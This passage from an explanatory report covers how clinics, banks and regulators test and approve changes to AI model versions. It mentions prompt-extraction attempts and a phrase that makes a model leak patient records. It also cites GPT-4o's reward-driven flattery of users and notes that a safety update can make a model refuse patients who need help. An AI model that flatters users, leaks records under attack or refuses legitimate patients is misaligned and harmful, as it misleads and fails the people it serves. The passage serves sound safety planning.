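| Sending risky requests to the old version | Chance of a wrong answer to those requests | Two models to run, lost improvements |
| Staged rollout | Number of applications hit together | Slower delivery of improvements and repairs |
| Different switching dates or providers | Number of applications hit together | More versions and prompts to maintain |
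| Monitoring and rollback | Only the duration | False alarms, keeping the old version available |

Limiting a failure's spread becomes more valuable if harm grows faster than the number of failed applications. If harm grows with the square of that number, halving the number of failures cuts harm by three quarters, while halving the repair time only halves it.

### A plan for the intake assistant

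The clinic's nurses first write down what the assistant must do, including the rule about head injuries in headache summaries. They then prepare 300 test patients in ten groups of 30. Some groups cover dangers such as head injuries, chest pain and overdoses. Others cover patients who write poor English, people who try to extract the hidden prompt, and patients who only want a repeat prescription and should not face needless questions.

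Each test patient needs a set of facts and a program that reveals them only in response to the right question, rather than a fixed list of messages, because what the patient says next depends on what the assistant asks. If that program is a language model, the clinic should keep its version unchanged during the comparison.

Running every case three times on both versions takes 1,800 conversations, or $18 at one cent each. But if all 30 head-injury cases pass, the clinic can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%, so passing the suite doesn't show that a dangerous omission is rare.

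The clinic can add some protection by having its own code reject any headache summary that doesn't say whether the patient has fallen recently, and then ask the patient directly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to improving prompts through testing, similarly recommends automatic checks of the output's format and software that can handle malformed replies. The clinic's check works whichever model the assistant uses, but it catches only omissions that somebody has foreseen.

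| Stage | What the clinic does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite, two days | Compares both versions group by group | No unexplained failure in a dangerous group, no clear fall elsewhere |
| Shadow test, one week | Compares the next step on 1,000 real messages, and a nurse reads the disagreements | No dangerous case in which only the old version was right |
| First patients, two weeks | Gives 5% of patients the new version for their whole conversation, and nurses read each one in full | No serious omission, no rise in needless questions |
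| Full release | Switches everyone and keeps the old prompt and snapshot ready | Does not apply |
| Every day afterwards | Runs 20 fixed cases and tracks how often the assistant asks the key questions | Does not apply |

At 500 conversations a day, nurses would read 25 of them in the third stage, which might take half an hour. They would read only 350 in two weeks, so this stage mainly catches common problems and situations missing from the suite. The whole plan takes a little over three weeks, which fits easily into OpenAI's usual six months' notice but leaves limited time to fix a failed test within Anthropic's 60 days.

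The daily cases are meant to catch changes that the provider has not announced. If fewer than, say, 95% of headache patients get the question about falls, the code can switch back to the old snapshot and alert a nurse. Once the provider has retired that snapshot, the clinic has to fall back on the telephone. The clinic should also record why it accepted or rejected each version, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends for regulated products.

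### When a security fix should come first

Sometimes waiting three weeks is more dangerous than switching. Take the earlier example of a phrase that makes the model reveal patient records, and suppose that only a new snapshot resists it. The clinic should accept the fix early if

(daily chance of an attack) × (harm from an attack) × (days of testing)

is greater than

(chance of a fault that a quick test misses) × (harm per day) × (days until someone notices)

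Suppose a leak of records does 100 units of harm. If the phrase is already circulating and the chance of an attack is 2% a day, the expected harm of waiting 23 days is about 46 units. If a quick test leaves a 5% chance of a fault that does 20 units of harm a day for three days, the expected harm of switching is 3 units, so the clinic should switch. If the attack instead requires unusual access and has a daily chance of one in 10,000, the expected harm of waiting is only 0.23 units, and the clinic should finish its tests first.

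The clinic will have to guess most of these numbers, but the comparison shows which facts to look for. The clinic should find out whether attackers already know the method and whether it works against the clinic's own app. It should also look for a less disruptive stopgap. For instance, if the app stops attaching patient records to conversations, the phrase can no longer reveal them, and the clinic can keep its tested model for another three weeks.

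If no stopgap works, the clinic can run the dangerous groups from its test suite, which takes about an hour, and switch the same day. Nurses then read every conversation in full while the remaining tests run. At 500 conversations a day and a minute each, the reading takes more than eight hours a day. A clinic that can't spare a nurse for this should turn off the assistant and have patients call instead until the tests are finished.

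## When does the law require a changed model to be tested again?

No law clearly requires a provider to retest a changed model for faults like the missing question about head injuries. The rules for models focus mainly on catastrophes, while those for products make retesting the responsibility of the company that builds the application, which may not know that the model has changed.

### Substantial modification in the EU

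The EU AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Medical devices that need outside certification can also be high-risk. The clinic's assistant might count as a triage tool or as one of these devices, because its summaries determine who goes into the urgent queue. The bank's complaint sorter and the coding tool are probably not high-risk.

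Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act (European Union, 2024) on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Makers can usually do this themselves, but an outside body must also assess most medical devices. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

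The Brussels think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The vendor of a recruitment tool replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the tool needs a new assessment depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such a replacement, so vendors have a reason to describe future changes broadly. When CERRE wrote in June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment.

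EU guidance on product rules lets a maker skip tests of anything the change did not affect. That helps a carmaker more than the clinic, which cannot tell from a model's design which tasks a change affects. The definition is also partly circular, because the clinic has to know whether an update affects accuracy before it knows whether it must reassess accuracy. In practice, it needs at least a quick test after every change.

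CERRE also describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and two others use the score, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to set alarm levels on the ward. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and the scores for elderly patients become more accurate. The other two systems now receive scores that differ from the ones their makers used in testing, and the ward alarm may get worse. Probably no single vendor has made a substantial modification, so nobody has to retest the combination.

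### What changed in 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for the listed uses was August 2026.

Private operators whose systems are already on the market by then stay exempt until they make "significant changes" to the design. This could discourage updates, because a clinic that launches its assistant in 2027 avoids the cost of an assessment as long as it never changes the design. But the clinic cannot keep the same model for long, because the provider will retire the snapshot. The regulation does not settle whether a change of model counts as a significant change in design. If it does, a single retirement could bring many exempt applications under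 the Act at about the same time.

The Act already required the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The regulation adds a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking this duty. A clinic could use such an agreement to demand notice of changes to the model. The Act contains little on how companies should tell one another about modifications, as CERRE points out.

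Supervision is also split. The EU's AI Office oversees systems, such as ChatGPT, that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. National authorities oversee most other companies' products. If one update harmed both ChatGPT users and the clinic's patients, different officials might investigate each harm.

### The EU's rules for the model itself

Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks. They must keep the information they give to downstream developers up to date. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains most of the detail on risk. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts drafted its safety chapter. Providers can use the code to show how they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption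 that they do.

A provider that signs the Code sends the AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. New tools, a serious incident, or further training that changes the model's abilities could do this. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

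This is the closest any rule for models comes to requiring a test before an update. But it covers systemic risks, not ordinary reliability. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers also have to look for others.

The Code asks for less work when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The provider has to show that:

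- the new model creates no materially different risk scenarios
- its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher, apart from negligible differences
- no other known difference is likely to increase the risk.

The provider then doesn't need to use independent outside evaluators. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

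This makes sense for weapons, because a model that has learned no more chemistry is unlikely to give more help with a chemical weapon. But it is a poor way to find regressions, because lower scores help a model pass, so one that has become worse at asking patients questions can pass easily.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish all this in a system card.

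The law lets developers decide what "substantially modified" means, but each large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it decides, and must then comply with that framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it had complied. Requiring companies to keep their promises also gives them a reason to make those promises vague.

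The definitions in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, narrow the law further. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

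If assistants at fifty clinics missed 100 head injuries between them, the harm would fall outside this definition because it would consist of many separate incidents and the model would have done none of the three things.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might find that a developer had ignored its own threshold for updates, but a developer could release and withdraw a bad update between two audits.

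### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. Under a law passed in 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that comply with it need no new submission.

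Under FDA guidance for AI devices, the maker should describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it every quarter on images from new hospitals. The plan could allow a release only if the new version still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans and raises no more false alarms than the previous one.

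This suits a maker that trains its own model. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn after release. According to *Recital 128* (2024), an introductory note to the Act, the maker must have determined the changes beforehand and included them in its conformity assessment.

Suppose the company behind the clinic's assistant sells it in the US as a medical device. It could write a plan to replace the current snapshot with its successor if the new one passes the tests on 300 invented patients. The company can describe those tests precisely but not the change itself, because it doesn't know what the provider will reward next year. The FDA expects a plan to contain specific changes that the maker can verify, so it might not accept a plan to adopt whatever the provider releases next.

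Even an accepted plan would work only if the company pinned the model, and pinning does not prevent changes to the serving software. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. Where applicable, it requires suppliers to agree in writing to give notice before making a change that affects whether their product meets the agreed requirements. Model providers rarely give such notice before changing their serving software.

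### The rules applied to two changes

Suppose all these rules are in force and a provider makes two changes like those of 2025. The first is a new mix of rewards like the one that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. The second is a rewrite of the serving software that contains a bug but leaves the weights unchanged.

| Rule | Who would assess the change | New reward mix | Serving fault |
|---|---|---|---|
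| EU high-risk rules | Maker of the application | Required if it affects compliance and the maker did not plan for it | The same, but the effect may appear only after release |
| EU Code of Practice | Model provider | Required only if it undermines the case that systemic risks are acceptable | Probably not required |
| California's SB 53 | Model provider | Depends on the provider's own framework | Probably not required |
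| FDA device rules | Maker of the device | A new submission if safety could be significantly affected, unless a plan covers it | The same, if the maker learns of the change |

OpenAI could probably have released the new reward mix without a full assessment under the Code. In April 2025, there was no sign that GPT-4o had become more useful for building weapons or attacking computers. The most likely exception is harmful manipulation. A provider might have measured flattery if it thought harmful manipulation included validating users' delusions, but the Code leaves that judgement largely to the provider. SB 53 would not have required a test for flattery, even if OpenAI had classed the update as a substantial modification.

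In the EU, even the provider's trial on a few users may legally count as a release. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that high-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, while general-purpose models seem to have none. If a trial did count as a release, the provider would have to finish any required assessment first and would lose some of the benefit of a staged rollout.

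The serving fault is harder to catch under these rules, even though a modification under EU law need not involve the weights. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. But Anthropic expected its August 2025 rewrite to leave the models' answers unchanged, so it would have had no reason to warn the makers of high-risk applications, who might have discovered only later that their systems no longer met the requirements. UN Regulation 156 handles this better because it requires carmakers to assess and record the possible effects of every software update, including those they expect to be harmless.

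### Proportionate thresholds and urgent fixes

Requiring a full assessment after every change would catch more faults, but it would also delay repairs. Suppose a fault causes fifty clinics to miss a total of one head injury a day, and the provider has a repair ready. The clinics would miss about 21 injuries during a three-week review. Returning to the previous version should be easier to approve, since the provider has already tested it.

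The Future Society therefore proposes different levels of review for different kinds of update in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. Updates that add features, for example, would still need a comprehensive assessment. Minor improvements would need a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety updates. Anthropic has likewise asked for flexible, lightweight transparency standards, under which developers would update a model's system card when they substantially modify the model.

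The Future Society's proposal may require more testing than it seems to. If every update of a type that could raise risk needed a comprehensive assessment, each company in the organization's changelog study would have had to complete more than one a month. Yet the proposal could fail to require an assessment of the change that broke the clinic's assistant, because a provider might reasonably call asking fewer follow-up questions a minor improvement.

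Labeling an update as a safety update doesn't solve this problem either, since a safety update can also make a model refuse patients who need help. Urgent repairs could go out after a short test, with the full assessment to follow within a fixed time. That would avoid most of the delay without exempting safety updates from testing altogether.

CERRE warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems, and recommends excluding routine changes. It also suggests regulators consider periodic checks on the combined effect of small updates. For example, if only an accuracy loss of more than 2 points triggered a new assessment, four updates that each lowered accuracy by 1.5 points would not trigger one, although together they would lower it by 6. CERRE acknowledges that such checks would add to companies' costs.

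### Banks and critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems, whether or not their AI is high-risk. A bank covered by the Act would therefore have to test its complaint sorter when switching to a new model snapshot. If the provider changed the model without telling anyone, the bank would have to rely on monitoring to detect the change.

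The same law lets EU financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors could still examine some of the risks when a bank buys a model through a designated cloud company. They can inspect these companies and make recommendations, but they do not approve their updates.

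The UK has had a similar regime since January 2025, under which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the Treasury had not designated any, and urged it to designate AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Designation would let supervisors ask what a provider tests before an update and how quickly it warns banks about a fault. It would not help the clinic directly, because these powers exist to protect the financial system.
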